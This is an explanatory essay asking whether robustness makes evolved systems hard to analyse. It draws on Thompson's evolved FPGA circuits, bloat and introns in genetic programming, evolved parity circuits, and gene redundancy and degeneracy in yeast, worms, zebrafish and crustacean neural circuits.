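By 1999, after months of analysis, Thompson and Paul Layzell could explain most of how this circuit works. The popular story that nobody understands it was close to the truth when Thompson first described the circuit. *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field by Gordon and Bentley, notes that Thompson and Layzell called its workings "bizarre" and that some of its mechanisms are still not fully understood.

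The two began by pretending that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw a logic diagram with three groups of gates, A, B and C. Groups A and B contain loops where signals can circulate and oscillate. But one input of an AND or OR gate can fix the gate's output regardless of the other input, as a 1 does at an OR gate. When the circuit's input is high, a cascade of gates fixed in this way breaks every loop in A and B, and both groups become static within 20 nanoseconds. Group C is a loop that holds the output steady.

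The output changes only right after the input falls from high to low, and it settles at the correct level within 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit responds to how long the input has been high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. Yet Thompson and Layzell found no activity in the circuit while the input was high. Its power consumption fell to the resting level, and probes in the loops detected nothing. They also built a detector for extremely short pulses out of two spare cells, and it registered none.

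To understand the final circuit, the two researchers examined its earliest ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each high pulse, the ancestor's output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. In the final circuit, group A similarly starts to oscillate in one of two ways when the pulse ends. Groups B and C turn the difference between these oscillations during the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. The researchers reproduced this conversion in a simulation.

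This also explained the unconnected cells, which apparently fine-tune the timing. The conversion depends on exact delays in the signals from A to B and C, and the unconnected cells all lie on or right beside the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip.

The reason group A starts differently after a long pulse than after a short one remains unexplained. Some property of the chip must change slowly while the logic is static. Thompson and Layzell guessed that an unknown stray capacitance charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, self-heating and metastability, in which a storage element hovers between 0 and 1. Neither their digital simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips ever distinguished the tones.

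They could still answer a question that matters to an engineer, which is whether the circuit might behave normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to a different mode, as some systems do. Half-second tests during evolution would not reveal this. But the logic returns to a fixed state every time the input goes high, which happens at least a thousand times a second with these tones. The circuit's own dynamics therefore have little opportunity to change its behaviour, so a switch of this kind is very unlikely. An outsider could check this argument without knowing how the timing works.

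The same argument doesn't cover heat, ageing or a move to a different chip, where the unexplained effect is likely to matter most. An engineer could protect against these by enclosing the circuit in a simpler recovery mechanism that is easier to verify.

This circuit is bad evidence for the opacity view. It was hard to read because it relied on physical effects that digital design suppresses. Those effects were also part of why it was fragile, and nothing in the analysis showed that they protected it against disturbances.

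This case doesn't fit the simplest form of the budget view either, because 68 cells that might have gone towards a clearer layout sat unused. The score didn't reward clarity, so selection didn't favour using them that way. But a readable design without a clock may need more than 100 cells, in which case there were too few for one. Thompson believed that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, but accepted that a genius might prove him wrong.

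### The same task in varied conditions

Thompson tried to make the circuits less fragile by testing every candidate in many conditions at once. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) uses an "operational envelope", the range of conditions in which the circuit must work. According to Gordon and Bentley, the envelope covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, output load, and position on the chip. Thompson took the final population from the original experiment and continued evolving it on five chips held at the extremes of the envelope. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

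Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, then evolved a new tone discriminator for robustness and also offered it a clock. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a student report on the experiment, give the details. Every candidate ran on four XC6216 chips, which differed in temperature, power supply and other respects, and it used a different region of each chip. If E₁ to E₄ are the scores on the four chips, the candidate's overall score was

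F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

If a circuit scored 0.9 on three chips and 0.2 on the fourth, its average would be 0.725, but F would be only 0.2. A circuit therefore gained nothing by exploiting a peculiarity of one chip if it failed on another. The score also penalized stray switching in the output.

A 6 MHz crystal outside the chips supplied the clock signal. Each cell could operate in step with the clock, independently of it, or with some mix of the two, and the circuit as a whole did not have to use it.

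The evolved circuit used the clock and worked on all four chips. According to Silva and Floriano, it ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change in its output and kept working when the temperature fell to −50°C. Its one flaw was that it took several cycles to respond to a change in tone, when half a cycle would have been ideal.

The circuit was also far easier to model. Thompson and Layzell entered the design into PSpice, a standard circuit simulator, using clean binary signals and a delay for each component. Gordon and Bentley report that the simulated circuit behaved exactly like the real one, and Silva and Floriano add that the simulation needed no fine-tuning. The circuit therefore fit the digital model of electronics, although nothing had forced it to.

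The mechanism depends mainly on three cells, which, according to Silva and Floriano, oscillate differently for each tone. The oscillator ends a cycle in the opposite state from where it started if it switches an odd number of times, and in the same state if it switches an even number of times. That alone would give a constant output for one tone and an alternating output for the other. The remaining cells delay a signal that feeds back into the oscillator, and this feedback makes the output steady for both tones.

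A human engineer would probably not have designed the circuit this way. The simulation showed many transients, brief signals that appear before the logic settles. Thompson inferred that evolution can find circuits that are robust because they obey the digital model, but that people would not normally consider. Silva and Floriano still concluded that nobody fully understood the circuit's behaviour.

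Legibility therefore improved mainly on one measure, the accuracy of a simpler model, but that improvement is useful in practice. When Thompson and Layzell probed the unclocked circuit, the probe sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour they were trying to observe. With a faithful simulation, an auditor can inspect every signal without touching the hardware. On a computer of the day, however, the simulation ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip.

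Robustness of this kind should make a circuit more predictable. Manufacturers guarantee that a chip will behave digitally across a stated range of conditions if designers follow certain rules. They don't guarantee its exact delays or stray capacitances, which vary with temperature and from chip to chip. A circuit that has to work on many chips can't depend much on the exact values of these properties, so it relies largely on what the chips have in common, which is also what a general-purpose simulator represents. This argument supports the clarity view, but only for robustness to changed surroundings, and only where people already have a good model of the stable properties.

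### The added clock

Thompson and Layzell changed the conditions and added the clock in the same experiment, which seriously weakens the comparison. A 6 MHz clock ticks 300 times while the 10 kHz wave is high and 3,000 times while the 1 kHz wave is high, and a crystal's frequency changes very little with temperature. Circuits that used the clock might have evolved simply because it made the task easier, and clocked circuits tend to be robust and easy to simulate. In that case, the demand for robustness may have contributed little to the result.

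| | One region of one chip | Varied chips and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No clock | Fragile; the digital simulation failed | Some robustness in four cases out of five |
| Optional clock | No experiment here | Robust; the digital simulation succeeded |

The most informative missing experiment would be to evolve circuits with a clock on a single chip. If a simulator could reproduce those circuits, the clock would explain most of the difference. If they depended on the quirks of that chip, the varied conditions would explain it. Simulating the circuits from the five-chip experiment would also help, since they became more robust without a clock.

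The experiments also differed in other ways. The original used a population of 50, whereas the later one kept a single parent and made three changes to produce each new variant. The later experiment also let evolution use the cells' storage elements and penalised stray switching. Moreover, the comparison includes only one final circuit from each experiment. It is still evidence against the idea that robust systems are generally opaque, because the more robust circuit was also more predictable, but it is much weaker evidence that robustness caused the predictability.

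### Replications on other chips

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, also reports that the frequencies of oscillators evolved on FPGAs were sensitive to temperature and to the physical piece of silicon. Work of this kind then largely stopped. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) attribute this mainly to Xilinx discontinuing the series of chips Thompson used. Manufacturers had also begun to encrypt their configuration files and stopped documenting the format, so researchers could no longer tell what each bit did. Independent engineers later worked out the format for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

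Whitley and colleagues used that chip to evolve an unclocked oscillator, a task Thompson set in 1995. They loaded the best result onto three other chips of the same model. On two it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. In a refrigerator at 7°C, the chip produced nothing for several minutes, until it warmed up again.

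They had also designed a simple oscillator by hand, a loop of AND gates with no clock, and run it on four chips. It worked on all of them, at frequencies between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. So an evolved circuit could work on one chip and fail on another that differed only slightly in speed. The result also suggests that a circuit without a clock can still transfer between chips. However, the comparison favors the hand-made loop, because it did not have to hit a target frequency.

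*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) replicated the tone discriminator on an iCE40. Its method allowed over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than previous approaches, which should make it easier to run the missing experiment with a clock on a single chip. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) also used circuits without a clock, on a low-cost hobbyist board. It aimed to show that evolution improves their performance in a practical time of hours to days, so it provides little evidence about the trade-off.

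### A controller that tolerated memory faults

The experiments above concern changed surroundings, but Thompson had earlier studied damage in the robot controller with 32 bits of evolved memory. The controller had to keep a two-wheeled robot moving and away from the walls of its enclosure. Its memory held a table that determined its next state and the signals to the motors. Evolution set the contents of the table and also which signals waited for the clock.

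In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson (1995) simulated a fault in each of the 32 bits in turn by inverting it. With each fault, the controller drove the robot through sixteen 90-second runs in a virtual enclosure. The controller was quite robust to these faults. One fault did serious harm when Thompson made it permanent, but the population recovered its earlier performance after 10 more generations.

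Each of these faults has the same effect as a mutation, so the evolutionary pressure towards designs that tolerate mutation applies here too. Thompson illustrated that pressure with strings of five bits. The string 00000 scores 10, but all its close relatives score 0. The string 11111 scores only 9, but any string one bit away from it scores 5. Suppose that each bit flips with probability 1/5 when a string reproduces. The expected scores of the offspring are then approximately

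from 00000: 0.328 × 10 ≈ 3.3

from 11111: 0.328 × 9 + 0.410 × 5 ≈ 5.0

where 0.328 is the chance that no bit flips and 0.410 is the chance that exactly one does. (Larger numbers of flips add almost nothing.) Thompson started whole populations at 00000, and after 200 generations they had nearly always moved to the neighbourhood of 11111, even though its peak was lower.

The effect may be small in practice. On more realistic simulated problems, it reduced the harm from a single mutation by only 5%, compared with the 10% mentioned earlier. Thompson could not say how much of the controller's tolerance came from this effect and how much from its basic architecture, because he had no equally good controller from another source to compare it with.

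The controller doesn't show that tolerance of faults requires opacity, either. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) evolved a robot controller with and without conventional design constraints, and found that the unconstrained version exploited the hardware's extra capabilities. Freedom over timing alone could therefore explain its strange behaviour. A direct test would compare how well the two versions survive the same memory faults.

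Research on other evolved circuits suggests that spare parts are not the main source of their fault tolerance. Gordon and Bentley describe a study of evolved sorting networks, which are circuits that sort their inputs. Robustness to faults first rose with network size and then fell, so unused gates could not have been its only source. They also describe Layzell's work on faults that disable the best circuit in a population but leave another member working. Layzell traced this to descendants of an older, quite different design that had once been the best.

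## Does protective code hide how evolved programs work?

On Thompson's chip, evolution could leave cells idle but could not add any. Evolved computer programs can usually grow, and many fill up with code that does nothing. One theory is that this code protects the useful part of a program during breeding. If so, evolved programs look like good evidence for the opacity view, because the code that makes them robust also hides the useful part.

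Genetic programming breeds programs by artificial evolution. The algorithm scores each program on a set of test cases and otherwise works much like Thompson's. The programs are often trees. Each leaf is an input or a constant, every other node applies an operation such as addition to the values from the nodes directly below it, and the root gives the output. In crossover, the main source of variation in many systems, the algorithm copies one parent but replaces a randomly chosen subtree with one from the other parent.

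An intron is code that has no effect on a program's output, such as a double negation or a branch that runs only if 2 is less than 1. Bloat is growth in program size without a matching improvement in score, and most of the added code is usually introns. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) bred programs for up to a million generations, and some grew to almost 400 million instructions.

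### How useless code can protect a program

The protection theory starts from the fact that crossover is usually harmful. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, found that its most common effect was to make a program much worse, and its next most common effect was to change nothing. A program that consists mostly of introns offers crossover a smaller target. Their formula for a program's expected share of the next generation is approximately

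next share = present share × (f / average f) × (1 − c × (E / L) × d)

where f is the program's fitness (its score), c is the crossover rate, E is the effective length (the amount of code that affects the output), L is the total length, and d is the chance that a crossover in effective code does damage. They call f multiplied by the last bracket the program's "effective fitness".

Suppose two programs have the same fitness and 20 effective nodes each, but one has 40 nodes in total and the other has 400. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the last bracket is

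40 nodes: 1 − 0.9 × (20/40) × 0.8 = 0.64

400 nodes: 1 − 0.9 × (20/400) × 0.8 = 0.964

The longer program leaves about 51% more intact copies than the shorter one. If its fitness were a third lower, the two would leave about the same number. The benefit soon levels off, since growing to 4,000 nodes would raise the factor only to 0.996.

Shortening a program's effective code also protects it. If the 40-node program did the same job with 10 effective nodes instead of 20, its factor would rise from 0.64 to 0.82. The theory therefore predicts long programs with little effective code, and Nordin and Banzhaf observed this when they evolved programs to match a polynomial. To measure effective length, they replaced each instruction with one that does nothing, and counted the original as an intron if no output changed. Effective length stayed small while total length grew exponentially. Their test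 misses instructions that cancel each other out, such as adding 1 and then subtracting 1, but they found these soon became rare.

This kind of protection is useful only during breeding. Crossover changes each program at one point, whatever the program's length, so adding introns makes it less likely to hit the effective code. Introns would not protect that code from faults that hit every node independently with equal probability. If each node had a 1% chance of failing, the probability that all 20 effective nodes survive would be 0.99^20, or 82%, in both programs. Introns therefore make a program robust to mutation (which here includes crossover) but not to this kind of damage, so a user loses little by deleting them from a finished program.

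Deleting introns during evolution is riskier. When Nordin and Banzhaf subtracted a moderate penalty for length from each program's fitness, the introns disappeared after some generations, but evolution then failed to find an optimal solution.

### Rival explanations of bloat

Introns may also accumulate for reasons unrelated to protection. Langdon and Poli's *Fitness Causes Bloat* points out that there are many more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour. For example, X behaves the same as X + 0, (X + 0) + 0 and so on. Once evolution stops finding improvements, it mostly finds programs that score the same as the old ones, and most of those are longer. *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, by Langdon, Soule and colleagues, also attributes bloat mainly to the number of possible programs growing exponentially with length.

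Another explanation for program growth is crossover bias. Swapping subtrees leaves the average program size unchanged but alters the spread of sizes. *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and Dignum, 2006) gives evidence that crossover alone pushes a population towards one particular distribution of sizes, and later work showed that this process produces a great many short programs. Suppose four offspring have 2, 4, 10 and 24 nodes, averaging 10. If the two smallest are too short to do the task, selection discards them, and the survivors average 17.

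In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Ratle and Sebag tested whether evolution needs introns by evolving formulas without crossover. Their method stores a probability for each rule of a grammar that generates formulas. Each generation, it builds new formulas from these rules, then raises the probabilities of rules that appear in the best formulas and lowers the probabilities of rules that appear in the worst. The task was to find the law describing how a spring and a damper, mounted side by side, respond to a constant force. The better of two versions found the law in 5 of 20 runs, and its formulas stayed almost the same size throughout. Standard genetic programming never found the law. Ratle and Sebag suggest that bloat may be a side effect of crossover.

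However, besides changing the crossover, they used a grammar that excluded formulas with inconsistent units, such as those that add seconds to metres, which made the search much easier. Crossover also isn't essential for bloat. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, found that programs grew larger when most of the variation came from mutation rather than crossover. They think that mutation did more damage in their experiments, so padding helped programs more.

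Why introns accumulate is still unsettled. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Kocherovsky and Banzhaf, 2025) describes protection as one prominent theory among several. If introns accumulate mainly because long programs outnumber short ones, then most of them are not there to make programs robust, even if they have that effect.

### How far simplification shrinks evolved programs

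Clutter doesn't make a program permanently opaque if software can remove it automatically. Banzhaf and Bakurov evolved programs for five real-world prediction problems, then simplified them with an algorithm that replaces a subtree with a smaller one when both give the same outputs on all the training cases. This made the programs two to three times shorter on average, and their behaviour stayed the same apart from rare rounding errors.

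When the algorithm also merged subtrees whose outputs were only similar, programs became 10 to 20 times shorter. These shorter versions explain the originals less well because they behave differently. The best programs lost accuracy, and under the roughest simplification they hardly improved over the course of evolution. In one example, the rougher versions consisted of a single node and were nearly worthless as predictors. The factor of two to three is therefore the better estimate of how much of these programs was clutter.

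Even exact simplification can mislead, because it guarantees the same outputs only on the cases tested. Nordin and Banzhaf give the example of a program meant to square its input but tested only on 0, 1, 2 and 3. It returns x × x if x is less than 4, and 0 otherwise. The second branch never runs in the tests, so a simplifier would remove it and leave x × x. An auditor who read only the simplified version would wrongly conclude that the original can square 5. The auditor can avoid this mistake by requiring that the simplified program be used instead of the original.

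Longer runs produce far more clutter. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved programs for a task with six binary inputs, two of which select which of the other four to copy to the output. After 400 generations, one typical program had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 were effective. The tests covered all 64 possible inputs, so there were no untested inputs on which the rest could matter. By generation 4,000, programs in the population ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes. Their combined effective code occupied only 721 positions around the root, and almost all the programs shared 82 of these, so understanding one program would make the others much easier to understand.

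The stripped code has 111 effective instructions, more than four times what the task requires, because a person can write the same function as a tree of 25 nodes with the same four operations (AND, OR, NAND and NOR). A patient reader could still follow the stripped code.

In Langdon's runs, the protection came mostly from subtrees that had come to give the same output on every test. If one input to an AND node is always 0, for example, the code beneath the other input can't affect the node's output. In a typical run with a population of 500, once every program had reached the top score, only about two crossovers per generation changed effective code, and about 40% of these lowered the score. The other 498 or so changed only code beneath a constant, and about 0.4% of those lowered the score.

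These runs give some support to the protection theory over crossover bias. When two parents with perfect scores produced a worse offspring, the parent that supplied its root was smaller than average 90% of the time, as expected if small programs are more vulnerable. Harmful crossovers also tended to remove more code than they added, which fits crossover bias, but this effect was much smaller.

Langdon also proposed a limit to bloat. Once programs are so long that crossover damages a core less than once per generation in the whole population, selection should barely favour longer ones. This should happen at a length of roughly the population size times the core size, which is 248,500 nodes for a population of 500 and a core of 497 nodes. Langdon tested this with populations of 50, where the limit should be about 25,000 nodes. Programs at times grew to millions of nodes but later shrank, and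 the median of the average size was 42,507. The prediction was only roughly right, but programs did stop growing continuously, as expected if damage to the core drives growth.

### Code that runs but rarely affects the answer

Some code is active, but operations further up the tree mask its effects. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how common this is in programs evolved to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. Langdon bred programs for 1,000 generations to obtain large ones, then took one from each of ten runs, with sizes from 771 to 131,159 nodes. Langdon replaced the value at each node with a random integer while the program was running, once for each of the 20 test cases. The program's output did not change in 99.7% of these 9,743,720 trials. Adding 1 to the value instead gave almost the same result.

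Errors can stop spreading because computation loses information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so an error that changes one into the other has no effect on code that receives only the result. Multiplying by zero discards the other number. In the Fibonacci programs, errors most often stopped at a function that looks up an earlier answer and returns a default value if the requested position is invalid, so an error that changes one invalid position into another makes no difference. On average, the share of errors still spreading fell a hundredfold for every 14 to 23 levels of the tree.

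Masking makes the list of important nodes short. Five of the ten programs produced all 20 numbers correctly, and Langdon's percentages imply that only 17 to 58 nodes in each of these could change any answer when disturbed alone. The program with 17 such nodes had 53,305 nodes in total, while the one with 58 had only 771.

However, such a list can be incomplete, as with the two-copy circuit, because Langdon disturbed only one node at a time. Suppose two subtrees both output 0 and the node above multiplies them. Changing only one output to 1 leaves the product at 0, but changing both makes it 1. The experiment doesn't show how common such pairs are.

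Masking also makes faults harder to find by testing, because the more internal errors a program masks, the fewer show up in its output. Langdon estimates that to detect most errors, a check must be within about five to seven levels of them. Robustness to damage therefore conflicts with auditing, at least when the auditor can observe only the output. An auditor who can place checks inside the program can find faults much more easily.

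Ordinary software, like evolved code, tolerates many random changes. Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, including 14 production software projects, and found that over 30% of the changes were neutral. People can read and maintain such software, so tolerance of random changes does not by itself make code unreadable.

### Selection for robustness in evolved circuits

Bloat makes it hard to tell what selection for robustness does to the working part of a system. Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017), in *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity*, studied this in simulated circuits with a fixed total of 400 logic gates in 20 layers. A circuit's genome determined the type of each gate and the source of its two inputs. Each circuit had to compute five-bit even parity, outputting 1 if an even number of the five inputs were 1, and 0 otherwise. Its score was the share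 of the 32 possible input patterns it got right. Evolution could leave gates unconnected, so the working part could be any size up to 400 gates. Milano and colleagues measured its size by tracing the wires back from the output, but they didn't use ablation to check that every connected gate mattered.

They compared two methods of selection. In one, 20 parents had one offspring each, and the best 20 of these 40 circuits became the next parents. When two parents have the same score, the one that is more robust to mutation is more likely to have an offspring that keeps that score, so this method favours robustness. In the other, a single parent had ten offspring, and the best of the eleven became the next parent. All the offspring have the same parent, so selection cannot favour those with a more robust parent.

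Milano and colleagues ran each method 30 times with its best settings, allowing 6 million evaluations per run. The method with 20 parents solved the task in 17 runs, while the method with one parent solved it in all 30, after about 301,000 evaluations on average.

Circuits from the 20-parent runs were very robust, since 95% of single mutations left their scores unchanged. But only about 43 of the 400 gates were connected to the output, so roughly 89% of mutations would have hit idle gates. Milano and colleagues report that just 0.52% of mutations to connected gates were harmless. This is hard to reconcile with the other two figures, which imply a much higher percentage, but in either case most of the robustness came from having few connected gates. Thompson had suspected that the tone circuit was robust for the same reason, because its working core was small.

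Across 600 circuits from these runs, the more robust circuits tended to have fewer connected gates (rank correlation −0.90). This is partly automatic, because a circuit with fewer working gates has fewer places where a mutation can do damage. Smaller circuits could also reach a smaller variety of functions within a few mutations (rank correlation 0.89 between size and variety). Milano and colleagues say the failed runs failed because selection for robustness led the population to simple circuits from which improvements were hard to find.

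A further experiment supports their explanation for the loss in performance. They let each of 20 parents evolve separately for a while, with only occasional competition between them, and all the runs succeeded. When they divided the population into competing groups of 2, 4 and 10, the success rate fell to 84%, 62% and 54%.

The evidence that selection for robustness made the circuits simpler is weaker. When circuits first solved the task, they averaged 61.0 connected gates under the 20-parent method and 61.8 under the single-parent method. By the end of the runs, the averages had fallen to 49 and 45. So the 20-parent method, which favoured robustness, did not produce smaller cores, even though smaller circuits were more robust within its runs. Drift may explain some of the shrinkage, since mutations reduced the number of connected gates slightly more often than they increased it.

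Milano and Nolfi (2016) ran a better test of this point, on a smaller parity task, in *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability*. They let populations of evolved circuits change for 100,000 generations, keeping only offspring that computed the same function as before. The working part of the circuits usually shrank when an offspring could replace any parent, and usually grew when it could replace only its own. Only the replacement rule differed, so competition over robustness to mutation probably does favour a smaller working part.

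Selection for robustness to damage had the opposite effect. In another experiment, Milano and Nolfi made gates fail at random during the tests, giving the wrong output, and based half of each circuit's score on the trials in which faults hurt it most. The resulting circuits had more working gates than those evolved without faults. They also solved the task slightly more often within 6,000 generations when tested without faults (60% of runs against 50%), so this kind of robustness did not reduce performance in the same way.

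Milano and Nolfi also describe the larger circuits as genuinely robust to mutation, because harmless mutations to working gates were about twice as common in them (2.1% against 1.0%). But the percentages for working gates add up to only about 10% in the larger circuits and 5% in the smaller ones, which suggests that they are shares of all mutations. If so, about 21% of the mutations that hit working gates were harmless in the larger circuits and 20% in the smaller ones, and the twofold difference arose because the larger circuits had more working gates to hit.

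According to Milano and Nolfi, earlier studies found that circuits evolved under faults tolerate them through degeneracy rather than redundancy, which is closer to what the opacity view predicts. But the number of working gates is the only measure of legibility in both of their experiments, and a small circuit whose gates each serve several purposes could be harder to follow than a larger one.

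## Does biological redundancy defeat analysis?

The experiments on evolved circuits measured legibility only by counting working gates. Biologists have gone further with living cells, removing genes singly and in pairs to try to work out what each gene does. Much of this work succeeded, though at great expense. It should have largely failed if backups defeat most kinds of analysis, as the opacity view predicts.

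### What single deletions reveal in yeast

*Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (Giaever, Chu and colleagues, 2002) describes a collection of baker's yeast strains that each lack one gene. The team deleted 5,916 genes, about 96% of those then known. Only 1,105 of the deletions (18.7%) stopped the yeast from growing in a rich medium, and about 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly. A geneticist who relied on this test alone would learn little about what most yeast genes do.

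However, a cell can survive without a gene even if it has no backup for it. The gene's job may be unnecessary in a rich medium, just as a frozen controller looks useless while the disturbance stays constant. Hillenmeyer and colleagues therefore exposed the deletion strains to many chemicals and environmental stresses in 1,144 assays. They report in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

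A strain put through more than a thousand tests could easily fail one by chance. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, a strain with no real weakness would have a 68% chance of failing at least once. How often a deletion has an effect is therefore more informative than whether it ever does. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) collected 14,495 published screens of the yeast strains in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*. They called an effect strong if it lay more than three standard deviations from the most typical result. Virtually every gene had a strong effect in some screen, but the median gene had one in only 0.6% of screens. If the results followed a normal distribution, 0.27% would lie that far out by chance, so one strong result is weak evidence that a deletion matters. For some genes, though, the rate was as high as 31%.

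Measuring which genes become active is a poor substitute for deleting genes to see which ones matter. Giaever and colleagues looked at genes whose activity rose significantly when yeast had to grow on the sugar galactose. Fewer than 7% of them mattered for growth on it. In high concentrations of sorbitol, the figure was 0.34%. The researchers suggested that duplicate genes might explain part of the mismatch.

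### Duplicate genes and distributed robustness

Duplicate genes account for at least a quarter of the yeast gene deletions that have no visible effect, but they leave much of yeast's robustness unexplained. Evidence from deleting genes in pairs also suggests this. Biologists call two genes a synthetic lethal pair if the cell can survive losing either one but not both, like the two copies feeding an OR gate. *The Role of Protein Interactions in Mediating Essentiality and Synthetic Lethality* found that 50.1% of the genes in such pairs have no duplicate, compared with 56.3% expected by chance. Few would lack one if the pairs were mostly duplicates of each other.

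The biologist Andreas Wagner argued in 2005 that "distributed robustness" contributes at least as much as duplicate genes to robustness against mutation. In distributed robustness, many parts contribute to a function, and no two need to do the same job. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, give the example of a cell that can make an important chemical by two routes. If a mutation blocks one route, the other may supply enough, even if the two routes share no enzyme.

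A cell backs up some reactions with alternative pathways and others with a second enzyme. *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness* examined yeast strains that had lost a gene for a "flexible" reaction, one that the cell can do without. Alternative pathways bypassed the loss in about a third of cases. In the other two thirds, the cell had another enzyme for the same reaction.

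Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems*, argued that degeneracy is present at every level of biology, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for example, six different three-letter sequences specify the amino acid leucine. They also argued that natural selection both requires degeneracy and inevitably produces it. If so, anyone studying an evolved system should expect many of its backups to look different from the parts they replace.

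Backup pathways are harder to find than duplicate genes. A computer can search a genome for pairs of similar genes, but an alternative pathway may look nothing like the one it replaces. Even among duplicates, similarity isn't a reliable guide to which genes can compensate for each other. Some work on yeast found that more similar duplicates did so more often, but *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* cites evidence of no such correlation.

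Distributed robustness can also produce the same experimental result as a backup, even when no backup exists. Félix and Wagner describe how the worm *C. elegans* forms its vulva. Six cells can form it, but normally only three do, in response to a signal from a neighbouring cell. Two proteins, GAP-1 and SLI-1, restrain the signalling pathway at different steps and by different chemical means. Worms that lack only one of these proteins develop the normal pattern, but in worms that lack both, too many cells form vulval tissue.

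This happens because the pattern stays the same over a wide range of signal strengths. As an invented example, suppose exactly three cells respond whenever the signal is between 1 and 3, its normal strength is 1.5, and losing either protein raises it by 1.

| Proteins lost | Signal strength | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Normal |
| GAP-1 | 2.5 | Normal |
| SLI-1 | 2.5 | Normal |
| Both | 3.5 | Too many cells |

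If an abnormal pattern counts as damage of 1, the interaction term is 1, as for the OR gate. Yet both proteins are always at work, neither takes over the other's job, and their effects on the signal add up. An experimenter who measured the signal instead of the final pattern would see each protein's effect in single knockouts. Better access to a system's internals can therefore solve a problem that looks like redundancy from the outside.

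### Knockouts that change other genes

In some cases a knockout causes the rest of the cell to reorganise, as Hickman and Rusche found in yeast. The protein Hst1p and its partner, Sum1, keep a set of genes switched off until the cell starts to form spores. When Hst1p is missing, a related protein, Sir2p, joins Sum1 and partly replaces Hst1p, so deleting the gene for Hst1p has a much weaker effect than deleting the gene for Sum1. *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes* explains that Sir2p does this only when Hst1p is absent. Studying normal cells would therefore not reveal the backup.

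Cells can also compensate for a deleted gene by increasing the activity of related genes. *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* cites work by Kafri and colleagues showing that yeast often does this. As a result, two standard methods can give different results: knockouts, which disable a gene, and knockdowns, which leave the gene intact but reduce the amount of protein the cell makes from it.

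In *Genetic Compensation Induced by Deleterious Mutations but Not Gene Knockdowns* (2015), Rossi and colleagues investigated why mutating a zebrafish gene can have milder effects than knocking it down. Knocking down a gene called *egfl7* caused severe defects in blood vessels, but most fish with a disabling mutation in the gene looked normal. To test whether the knockdown chemical was simply toxic, they injected it into the mutants, which already lacked a working copy of its target. These fish were much less sensitive to it than normal fish, so toxicity could not explain most of the defects. Related genes that could partly replace *egfl7* were more active in the mutants, but not in the knockdown fish.

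El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic Compensation Triggered by Mutant mRNA Degradation*, found that when a mutation makes the RNA copies of a gene faulty, the cell breaks them down, and this breakdown raises the activity of genes with similar sequences. Mutants that made no RNA from the damaged gene did not compensate in this way, and some had more severe defects.

Experimenters can avoid one source of compensation by preventing the gene from producing any RNA. Comparing a knockout with a knockdown can also reveal compensation that neither would show alone. But the comparison works only if they can rule out side effects, which is why Rossi and colleagues needed the injected mutants.

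### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Degeneracy can also occur in the settings of a circuit. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated the circuit that drives the pyloric rhythm, a repeating movement in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Their simplified model has three types of neuron that fire in turn. They used five versions of the first type, five of the second and six of the third. Seven connections link the neurons, and they tried five strengths for four of these and six for the other three. The number of possible circuits is

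5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated all of the circuits. About 20% produced roughly the right kind of rhythm, and about 2% (more than 400,000 circuits) also matched real lobsters on fifteen features of the rhythm. Paclet and Duprat note that circuits with the same rhythm could have connection strengths that differed by two orders of magnitude.

An investigator therefore cannot work out the strengths from the rhythm. Averaging over many animals can make the problem worse, because the average may not describe any of them. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 1. One animal has strengths of 0.1 and 10, and another has 10 and 0.1. Both strengths average 5.05, and the product of these averages is about 25.5, so a circuit built from them would not produce the rhythm.

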